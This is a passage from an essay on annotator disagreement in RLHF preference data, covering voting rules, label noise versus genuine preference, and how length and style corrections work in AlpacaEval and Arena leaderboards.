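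We can describe a voting rule as a way of estimating the truth, but that doesn't settle the question either. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that any voting rule fits that description if votes need not be independent. For example, the rule "do whatever the oldest annotator says" finds the most likely correct answer if we assume that the oldest annotator is always right. If votes must be independent, some well-known rules no longer fit, but a simple majority between two answers still does. An engineer who takes a majority vote could therefore be estimating a true label or settling a dispute.

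With three or more answers, whether a result is reasonable can depend on which of these views we take. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that Bradley–Terry training on people with different preferences behaves like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average position. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, while 40% rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% of the labels against each of the other answers. But B always beats C, so if we compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry model will give B the highest score. It will predict that B beats A about 58% of the time, although B gets only 40% of those labels.

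Ranking B above A is sensible if the labels are noisy evidence about one ranking, because B's perfect record against C is a reason to think B is good. If the labels are claims, that ranking goes against the majority who prefer A to B because of what people think about C. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, argue that researchers have focused almost exclusively on generalizing from labels to new answers and have neglected how to aggregate conflicting labels. That seems like a natural mistake for anyone who thinks of disagreement as measurement error.

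*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) suggests that Condorcet's reasoning may suit objective facts, but that developers who want to know a community's standards are estimating the spread of opinion itself. If 30% of a community finds a joke offensive, an estimate of that share can be correct or incorrect without any member of the community being wrong about the joke.

### What annotators disagree about

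*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines individual labels from two datasets to find out why annotators disagree. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each answer on a scale of 1 to 5, across about 12,000 pairs. The paper treats a one-point difference between the ratings of the two answers as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

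"Diverging Preferences" counts a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, excluding pairs where everyone recorded a tie or only a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, as were 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so its users would have seen less disagreement than there was.

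The researchers then read a random sample of diverging pairs from each dataset and developed ten categories of cause. A pair could have several.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
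| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal over the chatbot's abilities | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than annotator error. Their examples make this plausible. Some people want a 356-word answer about whether to buy a gold or silver necklace, while others would prefer a 53-word one.

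However, the authors assigned these causes themselves, by reading the answers. They did not ask the annotators. When three of them independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappa was a little under 0.6, which is moderate. It is also easy to name length as a cause whenever one answer is much longer, even if the annotators were really disagreeing about something else. (Asking them might not have settled it, given how readily people in Wu's experiment explained choices they hadn't made.)

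A bigger problem is that none of the ten categories covers careless annotation. "Errors" means errors in the chatbot's answers, such as a false claim that one annotator noticed and another missed, so inattention could not have shown up in the classification, however common it was. Inattention could produce a lot of disagreement. If four annotators each flip the true label at random 10% of the time, at least one will dissent on 34% of pairs, not far below MultiPref's 39%. Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These disagreements are harder to attribute to hesitation over close calls, but inattention could still explain some of them, because someone who misreads an answer can dislike it strongly.

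Annotators sometimes disagree because a prompt is underspecified. One prompt in HelpSteer2 reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server." In one answer, the model introduces itself in character as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it displays the command prompt of PostgreSQL, a database program, and waits for input. Both are valid interpretations of the request, but the user presumably had something in mind. If they wanted to practice database commands, the command prompt was the right answer, and an annotator who chose the introduction would have misjudged what the user wanted without being careless or having unusual tastes.

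### Is variation information?

In 2022 the computational linguist Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for legitimate disagreement between annotators, to distinguish it from mistakes such as misreading the instructions. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) argues that researchers first discarded this variation as noise, then used it as a signal to improve their models, and should now preserve it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German).

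One of their examples comes from a task that many people once considered objective. A hundred annotators read that technological advances generally come in waves and judged whether it follows that advances in electronics come in waves. Of these, 82 said yes, 17 said the statement left it open, and 1 said it was a contradiction. A majority vote would record only "yes". But the 17 have a point, since what is generally true of technology may not be true of electronics. The single vote for a contradiction looks more like a mistake. It would be useful for a model to learn that this inference is less secure than one on which all 100 people agree.

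Xu, Santosh and Plank therefore want datasets to include every annotator's label and developers to recruit annotators as carefully as survey researchers recruit respondents. When a system has to make one decision, they suggest keeping a record of the disagreement, as courts do when they publish dissenting opinions. They also distinguish disagreement from ties, since annotators who all say two answers are equally good agree with each other.

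*Hidden Consensus* gives another reason why a split vote need not involve a mistake. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge answers to 107 prompts. For each prompt, three of them said whether each of three answers was acceptable, instead of picking the best. One example in the paper is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. Someone who accepts both dates might pick 1963 if forced to choose, but that label wouldn't mean they thought 1957 was wrong.

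On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted more than one answer, so choosing a single winner would discard answers that most people were happy with. This result is weaker evidence that the pattern of acceptance reflects distinct cultural perspectives, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and random acceptance at that rate would give the same result on about 80% of prompts. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, since some defended the losing answers on local or practical grounds.

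The case for treating much disagreement as noise is also strong. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) accept that subjective tasks have no single correct label, but they reject the argument that every label should be kept because all responses are equally valid. On any task, some annotators misunderstand the guidelines or stop paying attention. Kraus and Kroll place tasks on a spectrum from objective to subjective. When annotators disagree about how many times the name "Susan" appears in a document, at least one has miscounted, but those who disagree about whether a remark is sexist may be drawing on different experiences. Comparing two chatbot answers can involve both kinds of judgment, for example when one answer is friendlier and the other gets a date right.

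They also warn against pursuing agreement above all else. In a story they retell, researchers wrote such rigid rules for classifying violence on television that the annotators agreed, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have accepted that classification.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested how much disagreement depends on the annotation task. Thirty-three computer science students judged 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data, with two students per pair, comparing the answers directly in one round and rating them separately in another. The two students gave the same verdict on 59% of direct comparisons, counting "no preference" as a verdict. They disagreed strongly on about 13% of pairs in direct comparison and about 10% of separate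 ratings, but mostly on different items. The overlap was 0.25 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

The authors infer that disagreement depends more on how the question is asked than on the answers. Random slips would give a similar result, because they would rarely hit the same pair twice, and nobody repeated a round in the same format. Either way, the finding is awkward for the idea that each contested pair divides people by their values. So is another of their results. When the researchers converted the separate ratings into preferences, a student's two verdicts on the same pair matched only 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different students' verdicts did. (Kappa, which corrects for chance, showed a somewhat larger gap, 0.50 against 0.40.)

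The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so clearer ones might have removed some of the disagreement. That would not necessarily have made the labels more accurate. Telling annotators to prefer the shorter answer, for example, would probably have raised agreement sharply, whether or not the shorter answer was better.

I think both sides are right about part of the data, and nobody yet knows how large each part is. Xu, Santosh and Plank cite *Diverging Preferences* for the claim that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of disagreements, but *Diverging Preferences* had no category for annotation error. Xu, Santosh and Plank acknowledge that reliably separating error from legitimate variation is still an unsolved problem. Even if we could separate them, concluding that legitimate variation is worth preserving for its own sake would require a value judgment.

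### Disagreement about the context

The PostgreSQL annotators may have had identical tastes but imagined different users. Pitis and colleagues think this is common. They borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to apply in all conceivable circumstances. Most preference labels are non-basic. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor, and the better answer to an etiquette question on where that person lives.

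In their model, an answer's score depends on the user's intent, and the prompt only partly reveals that intent. The annotator guesses it and then judges the answers accordingly. A reward model does something similar, so its error has two possible sources. Write Δ(c) for the true score difference between two answers in the actual context c, and D for the reward model's estimate of it. If the model guesses that the context is g, then:

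|Δ(c) − D(g)| ≤ |Δ(c) − D(c)| + |D(c) − D(g)|

Suppose answer A is 2 points better than answer B for this user. The reward model would estimate 1.5 if it knew the context, but it guesses the context wrong and estimates −1.5. The total error is 3.5, of which 0.5 comes from misjudging the answers and 3 from misjudging the user.

To test whether models can use context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preference. In one, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An answer about vitamins and the history of Hawaiian pizza is better for a nutrition class, and an answer about sales is better for a business competition. Without the context, every model scored close to 50%. With a short statement of what mattered, GPT-4 Turbo reached 90% and a smaller model trained on such examples reached 98.5%. People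 who checked samples agreed with the intended label at least 95% of the time.

The 50% was inevitable because the researchers balanced every example with its reverse. They also used synthetic data, designed to be easy once the context was known. The experiment therefore shows that context can turn an ambiguous pair into one that nearly everybody agrees on, but not how often this happens with real prompts. On 1,000 human choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the specially trained model matched 77.2% without context and only slightly more, 78.1%, when GPT-4 supplied a plausible context.

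### The indexing problem

Whether a dissenting label is an error depends on what we allow the true label to vary with. In the earlier example, 70 annotators chose A and 30 chose B. Suppose we knew why each of the 30 did so. Twelve had a different kind of user in mind than the majority did. Ten had the same user in mind but care more about brevity. Five would usually have chosen A but felt impatient that day, and three clicked the wrong button.

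| What the true label may depend on | Labels for B that are errors |
|---|---|
| The prompt and answers only | 30 |
| Also the user the annotator had in mind | 18 |
| Also the annotator | 8 |
| Also the moment | 3 |
| Whatever the annotator recorded | 0 |

The top row corresponds to a labeling function in the usual sense. If A is the true label, every choice of B is an error by definition, even when the annotator knew exactly what they wanted. In the bottom row, no label can be wrong, and one annotator's choice of B gives us no reason to expect B from anyone else, or from the same person tomorrow. Annotators usually see a pair only once, so the label is often our only evidence of what they wanted at that moment, and it is hard to justify stopping at the row with 3 errors.

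Neither extreme is an empirical discovery about annotators, since the flip rate goes from 30% to zero with the definition alone.

Results on Chatbot Arena show how this can happen. When Pitis and colleagues also let GPT-4 see which answer the person had chosen before it proposed a context, agreement rose from 78.1% to 90.9%. They acknowledge that this gives the context privileged information. For almost any choice, one can think of a user for whom it would have been correct. In the limiting case, which they also discuss, the context is "the preferred response is B", and the label can't be wrong.

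A context chosen after seeing a label can't show that the label is correct. For a claim of error to mean something, we have to fix the context in advance or test it on other choices. If we say that an annotator chose B because they like brevity, we should be able to predict their choices on new pairs.

Statistical models of annotation differ on whether each item has a true label. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on annotator disagreement. One family of models, descended from a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, assumes that each item has one hidden true label and estimates how reliably each annotator reports it. If most annotators prefer long answers, such a model will rate an annotator who consistently prefers short ones as unreliable and give their labels less weight. Other models have no hidden true label. They predict each annotator's response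 from features of the item and the annotator, and could predict this annotator's choices very well.

Giving each demographic group its own true label seems a poor compromise. Xu and Jurgens report that demographic differences explain disagreement on some tasks, such as judging toxicity, but add little on others. Group labels would also make a 60-year-old wrong for disagreeing with most 60-year-olds, which seems no better than calling them wrong for disagreeing with everyone.

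### Which level does a use require?

A chatbot with no information about its user still has to answer the PostgreSQL prompt. Its developer needs a rule that depends only on the prompt and the answers, and has to choose A, B, or a third answer that suits more people. Training toward A is then reasonable, but that doesn't mean the 30 people who chose B made a mistake.

The rule also depends on how the developer weighs people's interests. Suppose 60% of users would find A slightly better, by 1 point, and 40% would find B much better, by 3 points. A majority vote picks A. Maximizing the average score picks B, because 0.4 × 3 is greater than 0.6 × 1. The "true label" for the pair would therefore depend on the rule as well as on the users' preferences.

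If the chatbot has information about the user, the developer can let the label depend on it. Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to simulate five users with different profiles, then tried to infer each profile from a few of that user's choices. Their model matched 53% of the users' preferences with no profile, 76% with a profile inferred from 32 choices, and 80% with the actual profile. Real people are probably less consistent than the simulated users, but a developer may not need thousands of labels from one person to learn their preferences.

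On matters of taste, agreement with the majority is a poor test of whether to keep an annotator, because it penalizes the 10 people who value brevity along with the 3 who misclicked. Checking for obvious mistakes on prompts with clear answers would be fairer. It would also keep those 10 people in the dataset, which matters if the developer wants to know how many users share their view.

For that last purpose, no individual preference has to be right or wrong, but the reward model must represent the split. Standard reward models do this badly. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap between two answers' scores could identify the pairs that strongly divided annotators. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing, Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even when trained on every annotator's label. Models that predicted a spread of scores for each answer reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65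 on HelpSteer2, which is better but still far from reliable.

Evaluations can have the same problem. When a language model judged responses on MultiPref, it declared a winner on 74% of pairs where annotators disagreed and 73% of pairs where they agreed. Zhang and colleagues also looked at WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as its judge. Among the 50 prompts their method rated most divisive, they found six underspecified ones where a chatbot had asked the user what they meant. The chatbot that asked lost in five of the six. They recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. That would stop the judge from penalizing a chatbot for a reasonable choice, but it would also remove some of the cases where asking the user is best.

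## Can statistics alone separate error from preference?

Suppose annotators choose the longer of two answers 65% of the time. They may want the extra detail, or they may be mistaking length for quality. A developer cannot learn how much of the 65% is error by collecting more labels or fitting a better statistical model without an assumption about what makes an answer good.

### One set of choices, many explanations

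The argument is simplest in log-odds. If an annotator chooses A with probability p, the log-odds of that choice are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between the two scores, so a probability of 0.65 means a score difference of 0.62. To allow for a length bias, we can split this difference into two parts:

log-odds of choosing A = [q(A) − q(B)] + b × [L(A) − L(B)]

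Here q is an answer's quality, L is its length, and b is how strongly annotators favor length for its own sake. Only q is supposed to determine the true label.

If we add c × L to the quality of every answer and subtract c from b, for any number c, the quality difference rises by c × [L(A) − L(B)] and the length term falls by the same amount, so the log-odds stay the same for every pair. Two researchers who disagree about c will therefore make identical predictions about every label, so no number of labels can settle their disagreement.

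The table shows three ways to split the 0.62 for a pair in which one answer is a unit longer than the other.

| Quality difference | Length term | Longer answer chosen | Longer answer chosen without the length term | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0 | 65% | 65% | The longer one |
| 0 | 0.62 | 65% | 50% | Neither |
| −0.20 | 0.82 | 65% | 45% | The shorter one |

Suppose the true label is the answer with higher quality. If the split is 0.62 + 0, where the first term is the longer answer's advantage in quality, the longer answer is better and the 35% of labels that favor the shorter one are errors. If the split is −0.20 + 0.82, the shorter answer is better and the 65% of labels that favor the longer one are errors. If the split is 0 + 0.62, the answers are equally good and the pair has no true label.

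An ordinary reward model has no separate length term, so training puts the whole 0.62 into the score. A developer who applies no correction has therefore also chosen a split between error and preference, by treating every systematic tendency as a preference.

### Inferring what irrational people want

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a more general result about inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer what people want from what they do. They model a person as a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behavior π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases.

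Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer already knows what a person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. They show that every possible reward function is still compatible with that behavior, because the planner, the process that turns a reward function into behavior, could ignore the reward function and always produce what was observed. A machine that tries to serve this person could therefore be pursuing almost any goal, and it can't rule out a result at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

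One might expect to exclude such contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Some of the least plausible explanations turn out to be among the simplest. Here are four explanations of an annotator who always chooses the longer answer:

| What the annotator values | How the annotator chooses |
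|---|---|
| Long answers | Picks the answer they value most |
| Short answers | Picks the answer they value least |
| Nothing | Picks the longer answer regardless |
| Accuracy | Takes length as a sign of accuracy |

The explanation that mentions accuracy may be the most realistic, but it is also the longest, because it has to specify how strong the bias is for each kind of question. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay. The effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to include this. Armstrong and Mindermann argue qualitatively that realistic explanations are always more complex than the degenerate ones, but they leave this as a conjecture.

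Their result about opposites is better supported. Any explanation of a person's choices can be reversed, so that the person has the opposite values and the planner acts against those values, and it will still predict the same choices. The reversal adds only two minus signs to the program, which hardly lengthens it, so simplicity gives us no reason to think that the annotator likes long answers rather than hates them.

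The length of an explanation depends on the programming language it is written in. Somebody could design a language in which their chosen explanation takes up a single character, and Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages only by requiring a "reasonable" one. But a language designed to favor one explanation would already have the answer built in.

A more serious objection is that people infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. But people don't share all of these assumptions. In experiments that Slovic and Tversky published in 1974, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some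 changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Another possibility is to look at how people reach their choices. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been playing as if his were even stronger. She may call his bet because she wants to win money and judges from the odds that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confident manner that his hand is better. Her call would be the same, but her reasoning would differ. Similarly, a recording of an annotator's eye movements might show that they never read the second half of the longer answer. We would probably call that careless, but that assumes a good choice requires reading both answers in full.

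Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. In an Alignment Forum post, he imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even then, finding a reasonable approximation to what the person wants would be an open problem. The usual way to improve a model is to make its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only imitates that person, mistakes included. To do better, we need a model of which parts of the behavior are mistakes, and Christiano calls this error model "the main affair."

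The same holds for a reward model. The three splits of 0.62 predict held-out labels equally well, so a developer cannot choose between them by testing on held-out labels. Christiano thinks simple error models are good enough in narrow domains, where people behave almost rationally. They are probably good enough for counting how often a name appears in a document, but probably not for comparing two long answers to a medical question.

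*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), a follow-up to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, assumes that we can deduce preferences if we know both the behavior and the irrationality. For a length bias, we can do this by subtraction. Suppose we padded some answers by repeating their content, and annotators chose the padded version over the original 55% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.20. If repetition never improves an answer, and if length has the same effect on ordinary pairs, then 0.20 of the 0.62 log-odds for choosing the longer answer in those pairs is error and 0.42 is preference. Without the error, annotators would choose the longer answer 60% of the time. The experiment measures the 0.20, but it cannot establish that repetition never improves an answer. Most people would accept that premise, though some readers find repetition helpful.

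### Assuming that most labels are right

*CleanRM* notes that noisy labels alone generally can't reveal the flip rate. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, 2022) gives an example in which 70% of the labels for an item are positive. The true label could always be positive, with a flip rate of 30%. It could also be positive 70% of the time, with flip rates of 10% for positive labels and 23.3% for negative ones, since 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.233 ≈ 0.70.

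The usual way to separate error from preference is to assume, as Chowdhury and colleagues do for their robust loss, that labels are right more often than wrong. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) makes a similar assumption for problems with more than two classes, and notes that it is common.

If each pair has one true label, this assumption settles our example. Annotators chose the longer answer 65% of the time, so the longer answer must be correct and the flip rate must be 35%. The assumption excludes the split −0.20 + 0.82, in which most annotators choose the worse answer. It is an odd assumption for anyone worried about length bias, because their worry is that most annotators may choose the longer answer when they shouldn't.

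The problem is harder if the flip rate varies from pair to pair. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* that we can't identify such flip rates without a constraint. They propose that similar items have similar flip rates, because people tend to mislabel similar-looking images in similar ways. This seems sensible, but it can't tell us how large the length bias is, because pairs with similar differences in length would have similar flip rates whether the bias was 0, 0.62 or 0.82.

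Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, instead give each label a confidence score, the probability that the label is correct, and suggest that these scores could come from a neural network's output probabilities. But as with the Cleanlab figures, a network trained on the annotators' labels only predicts what annotators will choose. Treating its 65% as the probability that the longer answer is better would again attribute the whole 0.62 to quality.

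### Asking several annotators

Repeated labels look more promising. Suppose several annotators label each pair, and their choices are independent given the true label. We want three numbers: how often the true label is A, how often annotators choose B when the true label is A, and how often they choose A when it is B. With one label per pair, we observe only the share of labels for A. With two, we also observe how often both labels are A, and with three, how often all three are.

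Liu proves that three labels are necessary and sufficient if each label carries some information about the true one. The proof that two are not enough uses the two scenarios below. The last row adds a third annotator to both scenarios.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True label is A | 70% | 80% |
| Flip rate when the true label is A | 20% | 24.2% |
| Flip rate when the true label is B | 20% | 7% |
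| One annotator chooses A | 62% | 62% |
| Two annotators both choose A | 46% | 46% |
| Three annotators all choose A | 36.1% | 34.8% |

With enough sets of three labels, we could tell 36.1% from 34.8% and recover the flip rates. This improves on having a single label, and annotation companies often collect three labels anyway.

However, the method recovers a hidden class that accounts for the agreement between annotators. Suppose every annotator independently chooses the longer answer 80% of the time, and the longer answer is A in 70% of pairs. The labels would then have exactly the same frequencies as in Scenario 1. The method would estimate that A is the true label in 70% of pairs and that annotators make mistakes 20% of the time, but its "true label" would be whichever answer is longer.

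If accuracy determines the true label, then these annotators violate the theorem's independence assumption, because their shared liking for length makes them err on the same pairs. Three labels per pair can't reveal this, because they provide three numbers for three unknowns and leave none to test the assumption. With more labels, we might discover that one hidden class is not enough, and perhaps find two, one related to length and one to accuracy. We would still have to decide which to call the true label.

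Liu's theorem also can't rule out a solution in which every true label is reversed, so researchers usually go back to assuming that annotators are right more often than wrong.

We could also collect more choices from each person. Suppose there are two groups of annotators, and each annotator judges ten pairs. In one group, everyone has a 65% chance of choosing the longer answer in each pair. In the other, half the people have a 90% chance and half have a 40% chance, which also averages 65%. About 9% of people in the uniform group will choose the longer answer at least nine times, compared with 37% in the divided group, so the groups are easy to tell apart.

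This shows that people choose differently, and a developer could use it to give different people answers of different lengths. But we still have to split each person's choices between quality and error. Someone who chooses the longer answer 90% of the time has a log-odds of 2.2, which we can divide as freely as we divided the 0.62. That person may like detail or may be easily impressed. Someone who chooses the longer answer only 40% of the time may value concision or may not have finished reading.

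### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Two widely used corrections estimate a length effect and remove it, which seems to be what the algebra rules out. In AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, a chatbot answers 805 instructions and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model. GPT-4 Turbo gives a probability that the chatbot's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the chatbot's win rate.

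The benchmark's creators originally left length alone because they found that people had similar biases. Once it became a public leaderboard, though, chatbots could gain a lot from writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore asked what the win rate would be if the two answers were equally long. They fit this formula to the judge's preferences:

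P(chatbot's answer preferred) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

The first term is the difference in general strength between the chatbot m and the baseline b. In the second, d is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge. The tanh function flattens out, so a gap of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a gap of three counts as 0.995. The third term accounts for the difficulty γ_x of each instruction, which may affect one model more than the other.

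After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for every instruction, and average the results. Suppose φ is 0.81, the other two terms are zero, and the chatbot's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.81 × 0.76, or 0.62, and the judge prefers the chatbot's answer 65% of the time. Setting the length term to zero lowers that probability to 50%.

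To test the correction, the researchers asked chatbots to be either as concise or as detailed as possible.

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Original | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | Original | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

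GPT-4 Turbo was also the baseline, so its original scores show that the judge much preferred the model's verbose answers to its ordinary ones. The correction removes most of this advantage. Even after the correction, an instruction to be concise lowers GPT-4 Turbo's score by about 8 points, perhaps because the shorter answers left out something useful.

Fitting the formula gives an estimate of φ because the data include pairs with many different length gaps. If the chatbot wins 50% of comparisons when the answers are equally long and 65% when its answer is one standard deviation longer, then φ is 0.81. This value describes how the judge's choices vary with length. Calling that variation contamination requires the premise that quality does not depend on length. Someone who thought that longer answers were better because they explained more could add 0.81 × tanh(d / s) to quality and set φ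 to zero. Their formula would fit every comparison equally well, and removing its length term, which is already zero, would leave the win rates unchanged.

Dubois and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. They imagined a cheat who cuts most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and leaves alone only those that are much better than the baseline's and about the same length. Because the truncated answers are very short, the formula can attribute their losses to length. In the paper's test, this trick raised the corrected score to 25.9%, although the uncorrected win rate was 3.7%. The researchers added a mild penalty on large values of φ, which makes the formula attribute losses to the model first, and the score fell to 12.2%. They could tell that 25.9% was far too high because they already knew that truncated answers are bad.

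### Style control at Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses a similar method for human votes. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, introduced it as "style control" on August 28 of that year. Arena's ordinary ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry regression with one coefficient per model, representing the model's strength. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, adds coefficients for differences in length and in the number of headers, bold phrases and lists. The regression estimates all the coefficients together, but the ranking uses only the models' coefficients.

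The length measure is the difference in length divided by the total length of both answers. A 520-token answer therefore counts as 0.02 longer than a 500-token one (a token is a word or part of a word), while a 40-token answer counts as 0.33 longer than a 20-token one. Length had by far the largest effect of the four style features. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

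Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may also be better in substance. They give the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer longer and may make it more likely to be right. The length coefficient would then include some of the value of good reasoning, and removing it would take away credit the model had earned. They hope to run randomized trials, which would show more reliably how much length itself changes people's votes. But even a perfect trial could not establish that people are wrong to vote for an answer because it is longer.

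Arena later extended the method to emojis and tone, to separate a model's "intrinsic quality" from "stylistic embellishments". A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that the second result reflects requests such as "Roast me", where users want the chatbot to insult them. A harsh tone is part of doing that task well, so a regression that counts tone as style may discount part of what made the answer good.

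### Mediators and confounders

Dubois and colleagues describe length as an "undesirable mediator", while Li and colleagues call it a confounder. The difference matters because controlling for a confounder can correct the estimate of an effect, but controlling for a mediator changes which effect is being estimated.

A mediator is a step on the path from a cause to its effect. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, blood pressure is a mediator, and a study that compared only patients with equal blood pressure would miss most of the drug's benefit. A confounder affects both the supposed cause and the effect. If doctors mainly give the drug to their sickest patients, those patients may have more strokes than others even though the drug works. We have to control for how sick they were to find out what the drug does.

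When we compare chatbots, length is mostly a mediator, because the chatbot determines how long its answer is, and the length then affects which answer people choose. The uncorrected data tell us which chatbot's answers people choose, while correcting for length gives an estimate of which they would choose if both chatbots wrote equally long answers. Both questions are reasonable, and neither result is the other with its errors removed.

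Accuracy is a mediator too, since the chatbot affects how accurate an answer is and accuracy affects the choice. We could add an accuracy term to either regression, set it to zero, and publish an accuracy-controlled ranking. The mathematics would work just as well, but nobody would want the result, because accuracy is a good reason to prefer an answer. Calling the influence of length "undesirable" is therefore a judgment that does not come from the regression. Li and colleagues acknowledge that "the definition of a confounder is to some extent up to our interpretation".

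Other leaderboards have separated error from preference differently. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that treats length, formatting and loading time as "confounding factors" and controls for them. Loading time has little to do with how well a chatbot writes, but someone who has to wait for every answer could sensibly choose the faster one.

### What agreement with human votes can validate

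The best evidence for length-controlled AlpacaEval is that it agrees more closely with people. Across 38 models, its ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's, up from 0.94 before the correction. The improvement is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07).

Those Arena rankings came from uncorrected votes, since the AlpacaEval leaderboard in the paper dates from March 2024, five months before Arena introduced style control. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its voters may focus on surface features, which could include length. If the voters' liking for longer answers is an error, the benchmark was validated against labels containing the error it was meant to remove. If it isn't an error, the result gives no reason to remove it from human labels.

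The higher correlation probably shows that GPT-4 Turbo rewarded length more than Arena's voters did, or in different cases. If so, the correction would help an automatic judge imitate those voters and make the benchmark harder to game, whether or not the voters were right about length.

Arena now treats style differently on different leaderboards. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena returned its ranking of chatbots that search the web to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style had different effects there. A bug report by andreferretti, *Text style control is out of sync*, shows that Arena was still publishing style-controlled data for its text leaderboard in 2026, and it prompted a manual update. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, since July 2026 Arena has also ranked models with reward models built from millions of its users' preferences. These reward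 models will learn users' preference for longer answers unless their developers decide to remove it.

In May 2026, Arena also began correcting for two new effects in votes from a feature that turns some ordinary chats into comparisons. Users favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena calls both effects biases and gives each its own coefficient, as it does for style. Hardly anyone would object to correcting for position, because being on the left doesn't make an answer more useful. Correcting for company is more debatable, since a user partway through a conversation may have good reason to want the next answer to resemble the earlier ones.

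## Can the developer's instructions or expert judgment define the true label?

Separating error from preference requires an assumption about what makes an answer good. The developer could supply one in the instructions to annotators, for instance by saying that the shorter of two equally accurate answers is better. An annotator who then chose the longer one would be wrong by definition. The developer could instead defer to experts, such as doctors for medical questions.

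### Three roles for an annotator

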